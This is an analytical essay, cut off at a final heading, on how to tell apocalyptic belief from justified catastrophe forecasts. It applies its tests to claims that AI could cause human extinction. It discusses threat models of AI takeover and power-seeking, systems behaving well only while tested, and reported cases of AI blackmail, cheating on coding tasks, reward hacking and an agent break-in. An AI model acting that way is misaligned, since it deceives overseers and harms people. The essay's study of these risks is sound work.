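# How to tell apocalyptic belief from a justified catastrophe forecast

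## What is being told apart, and the tests that have been proposed

Apocalyptic belief is the conviction that the present world is about to end or change beyond recognition, held for reasons that do not depend on the evidence. A catastrophe forecast is a claim, with reasons and some statement of likelihood, that a disaster may happen under stated conditions. Both reach the public as warnings, often in similar words, and most people who hear them have neither the time nor the training to check them. This problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), as well-known researchers and company heads warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or take control from humans, and their opponents compare them to prophets of the end of the world.

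Millenarianism is the narrower expectation that some upheaval will destroy the present order and put a perfect one in its place. James Hughes, then a director of the World Transhumanist Association, traced its history under the name "millennialism" in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His examples range from Chinese rebels who followed men claiming to be the next Buddha to revolutionary socialists and fascists, who promised a new world without divine help. In nearly all of these movements, the disaster leads to something good. Hughes argues that few people before the nuclear age expected an end with nothing after it.

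The word "apocalyptic" is a poor guide by itself. In *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, Jones (2022) revives a complaint that the theorists Judith Shklar and Hans Blumenberg made in the 1960s: scholars apply the term to secular ideas so loosely that it blurs real differences, and they end up using it to attack ideas they dislike. For example, when George W. Bush announced the strikes on Afghanistan, he said that terrorists might burrow deeper into caves. Two scholars heard a coded reference to the Book of Revelation, in which the mighty hide in caves from the wrath of God. Jones takes Bush to be referring simply to the caves where the Taliban hid. Scriptural echoes are just as easy to find in talk of all-powerful machines. Defining apocalyptic belief by the believer's reasons avoids this problem, because similar imagery is then irrelevant.

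The two categories can overlap, because one concerns how a person holds a belief and the other concerns the claim and its support. A warning can be true even if some people believe it in an apocalyptic way. Hughes calls the apocalyptic anxiety of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, "entirely warranted". He also describes different responses to the Millennium Bug. Old software stored years as two digits, and in the late 1990s writers warned that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Hundreds of thousands of engineers trained to rewrite the code, while some Christians took the fault as a sign of the End Times and some secular survivalists bought generators, guns and food. Analysts still argue over how much of the repair work was necessary, but the engineers and the survivalists were responding to the same danger, however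 large it was.

### The claim about AI

Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, two former White House security officials, interviewed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for their book *Warnings* (2017). Their account of his argument is a good introduction to the claim about AI risk. He argues that humans dominate other species because they are smarter, not stronger or faster. Engineers are trying to build machines that think, and those machines may come to improve their own design. If that continues, somebody may build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Unless its makers get its goals right from the start, it may pursue goals that neither they nor its users intended, which researchers call misalignment. It could then copy itself across the internet, take over power grids and factories, and influence people, not because it hated humans but because they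 were in the way. By the time anyone saw the problem clearly, it would be too late to fix.

Other people who warn about AI claim much less. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes the two public statements from 2023 that brought the subject into politics. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. The Center for AI Safety then collected signatures from experts and public figures for a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a priority for world leaders, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated that warning to the European Parliament.

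Someone could sign the second statement while thinking extinction very unlikely, but Yudkowsky thinks humanity is probably doomed. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. So "the AI risk claim" covers any claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Versions of the claim differ in probability, timing and the conditions they attach.

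Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI risk and found bold claims that were often unsubstantiated. They argue that the futures these papers describe can be neither proven nor disproven, and that a critic can only ask how plausible they are. Their evidence is limited to the academic literature, and they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Several of the papers they criticise also assume that a dangerous machine would have to be conscious or sentient, which Yudkowsky's version of the argument does not require. Their objection about proof is more serious, and it underlies the blunter charge that AI risk arguments are theology.

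### How many people expect the end

Apocalyptic expectation is common, which is one reason why a warning's popularity is weak evidence for it. Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues (2026) measured how common such beliefs are in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then ran a preregistered survey of 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people of no religion. Nearly a third of the American sample said the world would end within their lifetime.

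That figure need not match the national average, because the sample was religiously diverse by design, although StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) cites national polls in which 29% to 39% of Americans say they are living in the end times. People also mean different things by "end of the world". Billet told DW, for *American apocalypse* (2026), that some mean human extinction, others the collapse of civilization, and others a transformation that may lead to utopia. Answering a pollster also commits people to nothing, and Neil Levy, writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre in *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), doubts that many professed believers in doomsday really believe in it, given how they behave.

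The questionnaire covers five dimensions:

- perceived closeness: how soon the end will come;
- anthropogenic causality: whether humans will cause it;
- theogenic causality: whether God or another supernatural force will cause it;
- personal control: how much influence the respondent has over it;
- emotional valence: whether the end will ultimately be good or bad.

Each participant in the main survey then read about one kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including AI). Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as spending 10% of national output on it, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

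People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. People who thought humans would cause the end also rated the risks as more severe. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* (UBC Psychology) links belief in a near and human-made end, taken together, to more support for extreme action, whereas *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* (Petrova, 2026) links that support to nearness, and human causes only to the perception of risk. Both report that people who expected God to bring about the end gave less support to measures that might prevent a disaster.

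These patterns held when the researchers controlled for political conservatism, neuroticism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end would be a good thing supported extreme action against the risks more than others did, when one might expect them to sit back and wait. The survey was conducted at one point in time, so it cannot show that the beliefs cause the attitudes.

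The study is of limited use for telling forecasts from apocalyptic belief because its questionnaire covers what people expect but not why they expect it. A climate scientist who has spent a career studying ice sheets and a neighbour whose fears come from disaster films could give identical answers. *Apocalypse now?*, from UC Irvine, notes that earlier research had pictured apocalyptic believers as people who stop caring about the future. But Billet's respondents who expected the end soon wanted more done about present dangers, so a warner's demand for drastic action, though a popular shortcut for judging their reasons, is not evidence either way about how good those reasons are.

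### Hughes's four biases

Hughes wanted something more useful than a label, so after surveying the history he listed four distortions that arise whenever people think about very large changes. Two of them, utopian optimism and apocalyptic pessimism, concern the outcome. The other two concern what people can do about it: fatalists believe that nothing anyone does will change the result, and messianists believe that one leader, group or project has a unique part to play in it.

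Optimists and pessimists can share nearly all their premises. Hughes's examples are Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects humans and machines to merge around 2045, and Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 called for scientists to give up research in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology that he thought could destroy humanity. They agreed about which technologies were coming and roughly when, but disagreed about whether to welcome them.

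People can understate dangers as well as overstate them, so a list of this kind is useful for more than debunking. Hughes suggests that apocalyptic fears of bioterrorism, among other influences, diverted American health policy after 2001 from likelier dangers such as pandemic flu. In the same work, published twelve years before the COVID-19 pandemic, he adds that governments had perhaps felt too little apocalyptic anxiety about new infectious diseases to prepare for them properly.

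Hughes acknowledges a central weakness in the list as a test. People can agree that all four biases exist and still disagree about whether a given forecast suffers from them, because a realistic assessment may justify great pessimism. Sometimes an individual really does matter enormously, and sometimes humanity really is helpless, as it would be against a gamma-ray burst from colliding stars. Hughes recommends the list as a kind of "historically informed cognitive therapy" that helps people question their own reactions, but it does not tell an outsider whether to believe them. Outsiders can still use two of his warning signs: a refusal to consider that politics might change the outcome, and a habit of sorting everybody into friends and enemies of the cause.

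### The Cassandra Coefficient

Clarke and Eddy's *Warnings* proposes a test that outsiders can use to judge a warning. It draws on modern cases of people who foresaw disasters and were not believed, such as the engineers who raised the alarm about the seals on the space shuttle Challenger before it exploded in 1986. The criteria fall into four categories: the warning itself, the decision-makers who receive it, the person who gives it, and the critics who reject it. Scoring a warning on all four gives a rough measure of how seriously to take it, called the "Cassandra Coefficient" after the woman in Greek myth who foresaw disasters and was never believed.

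Yudkowsky is one of the possible Cassandras in the chapters on current warnings in Clarke and Eddy's book. In a commentary they published alongside it, they ask whether he is a modern Cassandra but don't answer the question or give him a score.

The investor Peter McCluskey tried the method on a warning whose outcome he knew. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, on his own blog, he took the case of Bernard Madoff, whose investment business turned out in 2008 to be a gigantic fraud. Many finance experts had smelled something rotten for years. McCluskey went through 24 of the book's criteria. Ten supported the warning, among them the warner's technical expertise, reliance on data and off-putting personality. Eight clearly did not, and six were unclear. One of the six was the warner's anxiety, which he saw no way to judge in a stranger. By category the results came out like this:

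| Category | McCluskey's score for the Madoff warning |
|---|---|
| The warning | Low |
| The decision-makers | Moderate |
| The warner | High |
| The critics | Low |

His verdict was that the book's advice would have led him to give the warnings about Madoff "somewhat low priority". The warnings were right.

McCluskey scored one case, and he already knew how it had ended, so his result is weak evidence. He expects that Clarke and Eddy would have scored it differently. Such disagreement is itself a problem for the test, because if careful users disagree on the scores, their prior opinions decide the result. He also began scoring several other warnings, including those about Al Qaeda in the late 1990s and the long-running joke about the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide, a chemical name for water. His answer to each was "maybe".

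A second problem is that several of the criteria, such as "Diffusion of Responsibility" and "Agenda Inertia", describe why officials fail to act. They help explain how a true warning went unheeded, but they don't help determine whether a warning is true, because officials also fail to act on false ones.

McCluskey's most damaging objection concerns the Cassandra of the banking crisis in Clarke and Eddy's book, who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. He writes that thousands of people of similar competence are always warning that something is wrong with some company. He judges companies for a living and ignores most of these people, because their good warnings look too much like their bad ones. Clarke and Eddy had mostly studied warners who turned out to be right, so the traits they found may be just as common among warners who were wrong.

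### What a marker is worth

That objection can be stated precisely. A marker is an observable feature of a warning, or of the people giving it, that is supposed to separate justified forecasts from apocalyptic belief. Its usefulness depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the share of true warnings that have the marker divided by the share of false warnings that have it. A warning counts as true if the danger was real, even if people heeded it and prevented the disaster.

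Suppose that 5% of warnings are true, and that a certain marker appears in 80% of true warnings and 20% of false ones. Its likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Now take 1,000 warnings:

- 50 are true, and 40 of those show the marker;
- 950 are false, and 190 of those show it;
- 230 warnings therefore show it, and 40 of the 230 are true, which is about 17%.

Working in odds is quicker. Before anyone looks for the marker, the odds that a warning is true are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives 4 to 19, which is the same probability of 17%. Without the marker, the probability drops to about 1.3%, because only 10 of the 770 such warnings are true.

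In these invented figures, the marker is four times as common in true warnings as in false ones, yet five out of six warnings that show it are false, because false warnings were far more numerous to begin with. The same marker would raise a warning's chance of being true to 50% if 20% of warnings were true at the start, and to about 4% if 1% were. A marker that true and false warnings show equally often has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability, which is McCluskey's point about Citigroup.

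The 17% figure also doesn't settle what to do. Acting on the warning risks a false alarm, where people believe a warning that is wrong, and ignoring it risks a missed warning, where they dismiss one that is right. A one-in-six chance of a bad harvest might justify storing some extra grain, but the same chance of human extinction would justify much more.

### Seven markers and a scale

Seven markers come up repeatedly in arguments about AI and earlier scares:

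| Marker | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Causal mechanism | A chain of steps from present conditions to the disaster, each open to dispute |
| Testable predictions | Statements about what will happen before the disaster, specific enough to turn out wrong |
| No date-setting | No fixed day or year for the end; any timing comes as a range, with reasons |
| Updating on evidence | Forecasters who change their estimates, down as well as up, when the facts change |
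| Willingness to bet | Money, reputation or major life choices staked on the forecast |
| Independent expert endorsement | Agreement from qualified people who reached it separately |
| Separation of belief from group identity | Members who can doubt the claim without losing friends, work or standing |

Two of the seven markers have precedents in the earlier attempts. Clarke and Eddy favoured warnings from proven experts, and Hughes's warning about friends and enemies of the cause is close to the last marker in the table. Some markers, such as the causal mechanism, describe the claim, while others, such as updating and betting, describe the people who make it. The same claim can therefore score well when one group makes it and badly when another does.

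A reader can grade a warning on each marker in one of four ways: met, partly met, not met, or cannot be tested. "Partly met" suits a case such as a mechanism with one step missing, or experts who agree but all trained in the same small circle. "Cannot be tested" applies when no available evidence could settle the matter. Many AI risk claims contain predictions of the form "if X is done, Y will follow", which can be tested only when somebody does X. A prediction about what superintelligence would do has neither failed nor succeeded while no superintelligence exists.

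Untestability is weak evidence against a warning if false warnings are untestable more often than true ones. They may be, because a prophet who wants to avoid embarrassment has good reason to prefer claims that nobody can check. How weak the evidence is depends on whether the danger could have produced checkable signs in advance. Often the fairest course is to treat untestability as neutral, with a likelihood ratio of 1.

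Combining the grades can overstate the evidence. Two markers with a ratio of 4 each would lift the warning in the example from 5% to about 46%, and three would lift it to about 77%, but only if the markers are independent of one another among true warnings and among false ones. They seldom are, because a group that writes down a careful mechanism will usually publish some predictions too. Both come from the same habit of mind, which an organised group of mistaken people can also have. When one marker nearly always brings another with it, the second adds almost no evidence.

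## Writing down the claim and its causal mechanism

A reader can look for a causal mechanism by rewriting the warning as a numbered list of premises that starts from conditions anyone can see today and ends at the disaster. For each premise, the reader then asks what would have to happen for it to be true, and whether someone could check it without first accepting the others.

### A count of days and a chain of reactions

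Harold Camping, an American Christian broadcaster, announced that the Rapture, when God would take the saved to heaven, would come on 21 May 2011. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, describe how he reached the date. He placed Noah's flood in 4990 BC. In Genesis, God gives seven days' notice of the rain, and the Second Epistle of Peter compares a thousand years to a day, so Camping read the seven days as 7,000 years, which run out in 2011. Other passages gave him the day itself. Written as premises, the last part of his case looks like this:

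1. Christ died on 1 April 33.
2. 21 May 2011 comes 722,500 days later.
3. God will judge the world when 722,500 days have passed.

The arithmetic is right if you count both the first day and the last and run the modern calendar back to the year 33, though historians can argue about the date of the crucifixion. But only Camping's own reading of scripture connected the number of days to the earthquakes he expected. Augenblick and colleagues point out that Seventh-day Adventists, whose theology is similar, gave more weight to other readings, including the verse in Matthew that no man knows the day. Nobody could find out who was right before the day came, yet Camping said there was "no longer any question" about it.

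Compare the warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would thin the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Their mechanism works as follows:

1. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere.
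2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
5. The chlorine atom is free again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Chemists could test each step without waiting for the ozone to disappear. They could sample the air at different heights, shine ultraviolet light on CFCs in a laboratory, time the two reactions and look for chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland did not know in 1974 that reactions on polar cloud particles destroy ozone much faster over Antarctica. Other researchers could add those reactions to the 1974 account and keep the rest.

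A forecast has a causal mechanism when each step describes something that causes the next. Precision is a poor sign of one, because Camping's numbers were more exact than anything in the ozone warning.

### Carlsmith's six premises

AI risk claims often come as a story or a slogan, which makes them hard to inspect. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks the worry into six premises about APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. An APS system would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It would also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably accurately what gaining power over people would achieve.

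He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The running product is the probability that every premise so far is true.

| By 2070 | His probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
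| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%, and said he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. He asked readers not to put much weight on any of the numbers. When he used low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

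People can check the timing premise by watching what developers manage to build and what it costs. They can also check the premise about incentives now. Lawfare's account of a later book on the same danger notes that businesses are already trying to build AI agents that act with more autonomy, because they might be profitable. Carlsmith's doubt was that specialised tools might together do most of the work without any system that plans and understands power.

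The premise that safe systems are difficult to make is the hardest to judge in advance. Developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, and they do not directly control or understand the objectives that result. But Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would catch many problems before release. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides this part of the argument into smaller claims that researchers can look for separately: some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, some will develop goals at odds with human goals, and some of those will seek power to achieve them. A good result is ambiguous, because a system that can predict what its testers will punish might behave well in the test for that reason alone.

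Everyone would notice a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He expected smaller accidents to come first, so this premise requires that people see them and fail to respond adequately. Nobody could observe the step from there to permanent disempowerment in time to act on it, but researchers can study parts of it beforehand. An AI system seeking power would need computers, money, human helpers or automated factories, and Carlsmith discusses how each could run short. He also considers how people have responded to past dangers. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, but decades of warnings about the climate have not stopped emissions.

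The last premise is a value judgement, so no measurement could settle it. Someone who expected the AI systems to create a wonderful future might reject it while accepting the other premises.

### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend a stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the words of AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their "one easy call" is that humans lose control of superhuman AI by default. Their argument starts with how AI is trained. A chess program trained to win will come to protect its queen because doing so helps it win, and they think training a system to succeed at harder tasks likewise makes it pursue goals.

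They then argue that training does not determine which goals an AI ends up with, using an analogy with evolution that the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. Natural selection favoured creatures that survived and reproduced, yet humans ended up liking ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception, which would have been very hard to predict. In the same way, they argue, developers cannot tell from an AI's training what it will want once it is far more powerful and able to kill them. Most of the things it might want would leave no place for humans.

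Evolution selected for one thing and produced minds that want another, so the analogy is some evidence about AI training. But it is a single case, and evolution was not trying to produce any particular desire. AI developers can watch for unintended goals and change the training when they find them. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, while humans will control much of the process that produces AI. He leaves open whether this control will be enough.

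Critics also object to the book's form. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the founders of the AI start-up Mechanize complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never lay out their premises cleanly and rely on parables. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog similarly says in his review that the book gives metaphors and parables in place of arguments. In a rebuttal of that review, Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, says that Yudkowsky and Soares do give simple arguments, then spend many words on intuition because that is what newcomers need most. Harms concedes that the main text does not fully explore how evolution differs from training.

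The disagreement with Carlsmith is narrower than the titles suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional prediction, "if anyone builds it", so Carlsmith's premises about timing and incentives don't apply. His other four probabilities multiply to about 10%. The comparison is rough, because an APS system may fall well short of superintelligence, but it shows that they disagree about how hard it is to make these systems safe and whether people would notice and correct a failure.

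### The dispute over multiplying

Multiplying the probabilities is valid because the probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Mistakes come from the numbers people choose and the steps they list.

Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that long chains of steps push the probability of any conclusion towards zero, because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a middling probability. At 50% per step, three steps produce 12.5% and six produce about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had also given a three-premise version of his argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. Soares put 85%, 95% and 95% on the same premises and got 77%.

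Premises often share a cause, so multiplying their separate probabilities can give too low a total. Suppose two steps each look 50% likely to go wrong, and both depend mostly on whether the government is competent. If the first goes wrong, the government is probably incompetent, and the second might then be 90% likely to go wrong too. The chance that both go wrong is 45%, but someone who forgets to adjust will write 25%. Harms finds this error, among others, in the review by Bentham's Bulldog, who multiplied the probabilities of five stages and arrived at a 2.6% risk of extinction or loss of control. Bentham's Bulldog knew of the problem and said he was allowing for the earlier stages, but Harms doubts that he allowed enough. Harms also objects that the five stages leave out other routes to disaster, such as somebody deliberately misusing an obedient AI.

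Carlsmith answered Soares with the example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction requires several unlikely events, and anyone judging it should multiply the probabilities. He advised finding whatever links the premises and making it a separate premise. He also thought that few routes to an AI takeover would avoid his list of premises entirely, since almost any such story involves powerful systems, a reason to build them and a failure to make them safe.

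Leaving steps out can make the estimate too high. Carlsmith's figures would have given 20% instead of 5% if he had gone straight from the premise that unsafe systems are easier to build than safe ones to the disempowerment of humanity, without asking how likely those systems are to cause a trillion dollars of damage and how likely that damage is to grow. A vivid story makes such omissions easy to miss, because listeners fill in the missing steps themselves.

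The choice of which outcome to break into steps matters as much as the number of steps. Soares showed this by making up a chain for survival, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Anyone who finds both that figure and Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe reasonable has made a mistake, because the two should add up to roughly 100%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three conditions. A reader can check any warning the same way by listing what disaster requires and what safety requires, estimating the probability of each outcome, and seeing whether the two add up to roughly 100%.

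### From "possible" to "soon"

A warning can have a good mechanism and still have nothing to support its timing. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that a century of technological doom scares have had this flaw. He thinks they begin with a sound point about an extreme, such as that enough warming, or enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth, would kill everyone. Then somebody describes it happening within a decade or two, on much looser assumptions, and the public takes the original point as support for the date. His AI example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra described the path she modelled as relatively unrealistic, and chose it because it was simpler to analyse.

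The objection applies to one of Carlsmith's six premises, the one about timing, which he puts at 65%. He says this figure comes from his own forecast, which his report does not discuss, and draws on investigations at Open Philanthropy. His bibliography includes Cotra's report. Replacing 65% with 10% would cut his total from about 5% to 0.8%. Carlsmith invites readers to make that kind of substitution, and a sceptic can do so without changing the other five premises because he states the timing separately.

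The best available reply comes from Harms, who was answering a different critic. He separates the claim in the book's title from two others: that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like present methods, and that it should take dramatic action to stop until it has better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares call only the title claim easy, and Harms says that whether humanity will build such a machine soon is not an easy call. This defends the title claim, whose truth would not change if nobody built superintelligence for 500 years. It gives less support to the demand to stop now, which requires some real chance that the danger is near. How large a chance depends on the stakes, as with the one-in-six warning, so supporters of a halt need not prove that superintelligence is coming soon. But they do need evidence about timing, and the argument from evolution provides none.

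### What a mechanism is worth

A mistaken warning can still have a causal mechanism. Landau-Taylor describes the fear, which the physicist Leo Szilard popularised in 1950, that bombs cased in cobalt would leave the whole planet radioactive for years. Each step had some physics behind it. On Landau-Taylor's account, the error was to assume that fallout would cover the globe, when weather spreads it very unevenly. Critics could find that error because the warning depended on a physical process they could study. Camping's followers and their critics had no such process to examine, so they could only argue about scripture until the predicted day arrived.

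A mechanism lets readers examine a warning, which is a reason to spend time on it. But false warnings have mechanisms often enough that having one only modestly raises the chance that the danger is real. Carlsmith's version of the AI risk claim meets this marker, although he took the timing from elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares's version partly meets it. A reader can extract the steps, but the most important one rests on an analogy.

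## Checking the predictions

A plausible mechanism can still be wrong. A good test of a warning is a prediction that someone makes before anyone knows the outcome, that is precise enough to fail, and that differs from what the rival view implies. For example, the chemists who worried about CFCs had an account that implied chlorine monoxide would turn up in the stratosphere, while people who thought the gases harmless had no reason to expect it there.

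People most often forget to ask how likely the outcome was under the rival theory. The likelihood ratio applies to a single prediction as it does to a marker. If an outcome has a 90% chance under one theory and a 30% chance under its rival, observing it triples the odds in favour of the first theory. If it has a 90% chance under both, observing it leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the prediction sounds.

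### Conditions that nobody meets

Suppose an engineer warns that a balcony will collapse if forty people stand on it. Her calculation also implies how far the balcony will sag under five people and under ten, so anyone with a ruler can test it without risking a collapse. By contrast, a villager who warns that the village will burn if anyone cuts down the sacred grove, but who cannot name anything that would follow from cutting a single branch, has made a prediction that cannot be tested while the grove stands.

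A vague condition makes a claim even harder to disprove. If somebody cuts down half the grove and nothing burns, the villager can say that the spirits only mind if the whole grove is cut down.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is also conditional. That isn't a flaw in itself, since nobody should test the claim by building a superintelligence. But "superintelligence" has no agreed threshold, so a believer could say that any well-behaved system was not yet powerful enough to count. A reader should therefore ask anyone giving such a warning to state in advance what would meet the condition and what behavior to expect from weaker systems if the warning is right.

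### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, argued in November 2025 that Yudkowsky and Soares have no good answer when asked what their theory predicts about weaker systems. The three say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but that without predictions about the systems that come before it, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable".

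Barnett and colleagues draw part of their evidence from today's AI. Millions of people use it every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendly talk is not much evidence about what it wants, because developers trained it until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could doubt anyone's friendliness this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible.

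Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about AI long before language models existed. Barnett and colleagues also argue that the two neither foresaw those models nor predicted that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly, and that when the evidence came in, they said their theory had been compatible with it all along.

The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks. People trust the colleague because they have long experience with colleagues, almost none of whom poison anyone. They have no such experience with machines that developers have trained to seem friendly.

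The complaint about evidence is stronger, because Yudkowsky and Soares do count some behaviour of current systems as evidence for their view. Their online appendix lists cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say these cases fit a theory of "alien drives" and not the theory that AI is easy to make nice. Suppose such cases had an 80% chance of appearing by 2025 under the alien-drives theory and a 40% chance under the rival theory. Seeing them would then double the odds in favour of alien drives, and not seeing them would have cut those odds to a third of what they were (20% divided by 60%). If AI misbehaviour is evidence for the theory, good behaviour must be evidence against it, though Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that it is weak evidence.

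It also matters whether other people would have predicted the same misbehaviour. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Mechanize essay argues that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in their training. Researchers had run into the problem by 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Anyone who knew that work could have predicted that later systems would exploit similar flaws, without believing that they would kill anybody.

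### The replies

Barnett and colleagues had said that the theory "would most naturally predict" murderous plots. S.K., replying to the essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that no current system could take over the world or survive without people. Even a system that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying, so the absence of such plots is weak evidence against the theory. This is a fair answer, but it leaves the theory with one fewer prediction about current systems.

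As another sign of alien drives, S.K. cites a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about it on Reddit, which few humans would do. Barnett and colleagues consider most of the misbehaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list human, pointing out that Hitler was a person. But humans have done nearly everything, so "human drives" can explain almost any behaviour, and "alien drives" is just as flexible a term. As far as the exchange shows, neither side had said beforehand which AI behaviour would count as human and which as alien.

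Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defends warnings about dangers that show no early signs. He argues that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that critics dismiss it as contrived when researchers produce it deliberately in a laboratory. Some materials do sag very little before they break, but an engineer who says the balcony is made of one should be able to break a small sample in a workshop. The laboratory demonstrations are like these samples, and the commenter claims only that they make the danger plausible.

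The replies also raise a question about what the critics predict. Suppose three people are watching a river in heavy rain. Ana says it will stay within its banks. Ben says it will flood the fields and then the houses. Carla says it will flood the fields and stop at the garden walls. When the fields flood, Ana is wrong, but Ben and Carla have both been right so far. If Carla complains that Ben has made no prediction that differs from hers, Ben can make the same complaint about her.

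People who warned decades ago that powerful AI was coming and would be deadly are in Ben's position. Their forecasts differed sharply from those of people who thought no such AI would arrive in their lifetimes, but much less from those of people who expected powerful AI to arrive and be safe.

Ben's answer still leaves him in a slightly weaker position than Carla. No single dry day can disprove his claim that the houses will flood one day, whereas a single flood would disprove the claim that they never will. Each safe wet season still counts a little against him if he gave each season some chance of a flood. The more certain Ben claims to be, the more he ought to be able to tell his neighbours about how the water will rise. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and admits to knowing little owes them less detail.

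Barnett and colleagues make a prediction that could distinguish their view from that of Yudkowsky and Soares. They expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, finding the faults and fixing them. They say this is why GPT-5 is so much more controllable than GPT-1. They also expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, which would give people time to correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think fixes that work on a weak AI may fail on a strong one, and that if they do, there will be no second try.

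So the test is whether fixes hold as systems get stronger. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in is evidence against anyone who expected no serious trouble of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about which of the two camps is right, because Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI to act in ways its makers did not intend, and Barnett and colleagues expected problems to surface while people could still correct them. If more capable successors also break into other systems after OpenAI has changed its training and safeguards, Barnett and colleagues will have a harder time explaining it.

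### Gold at the Olympiad

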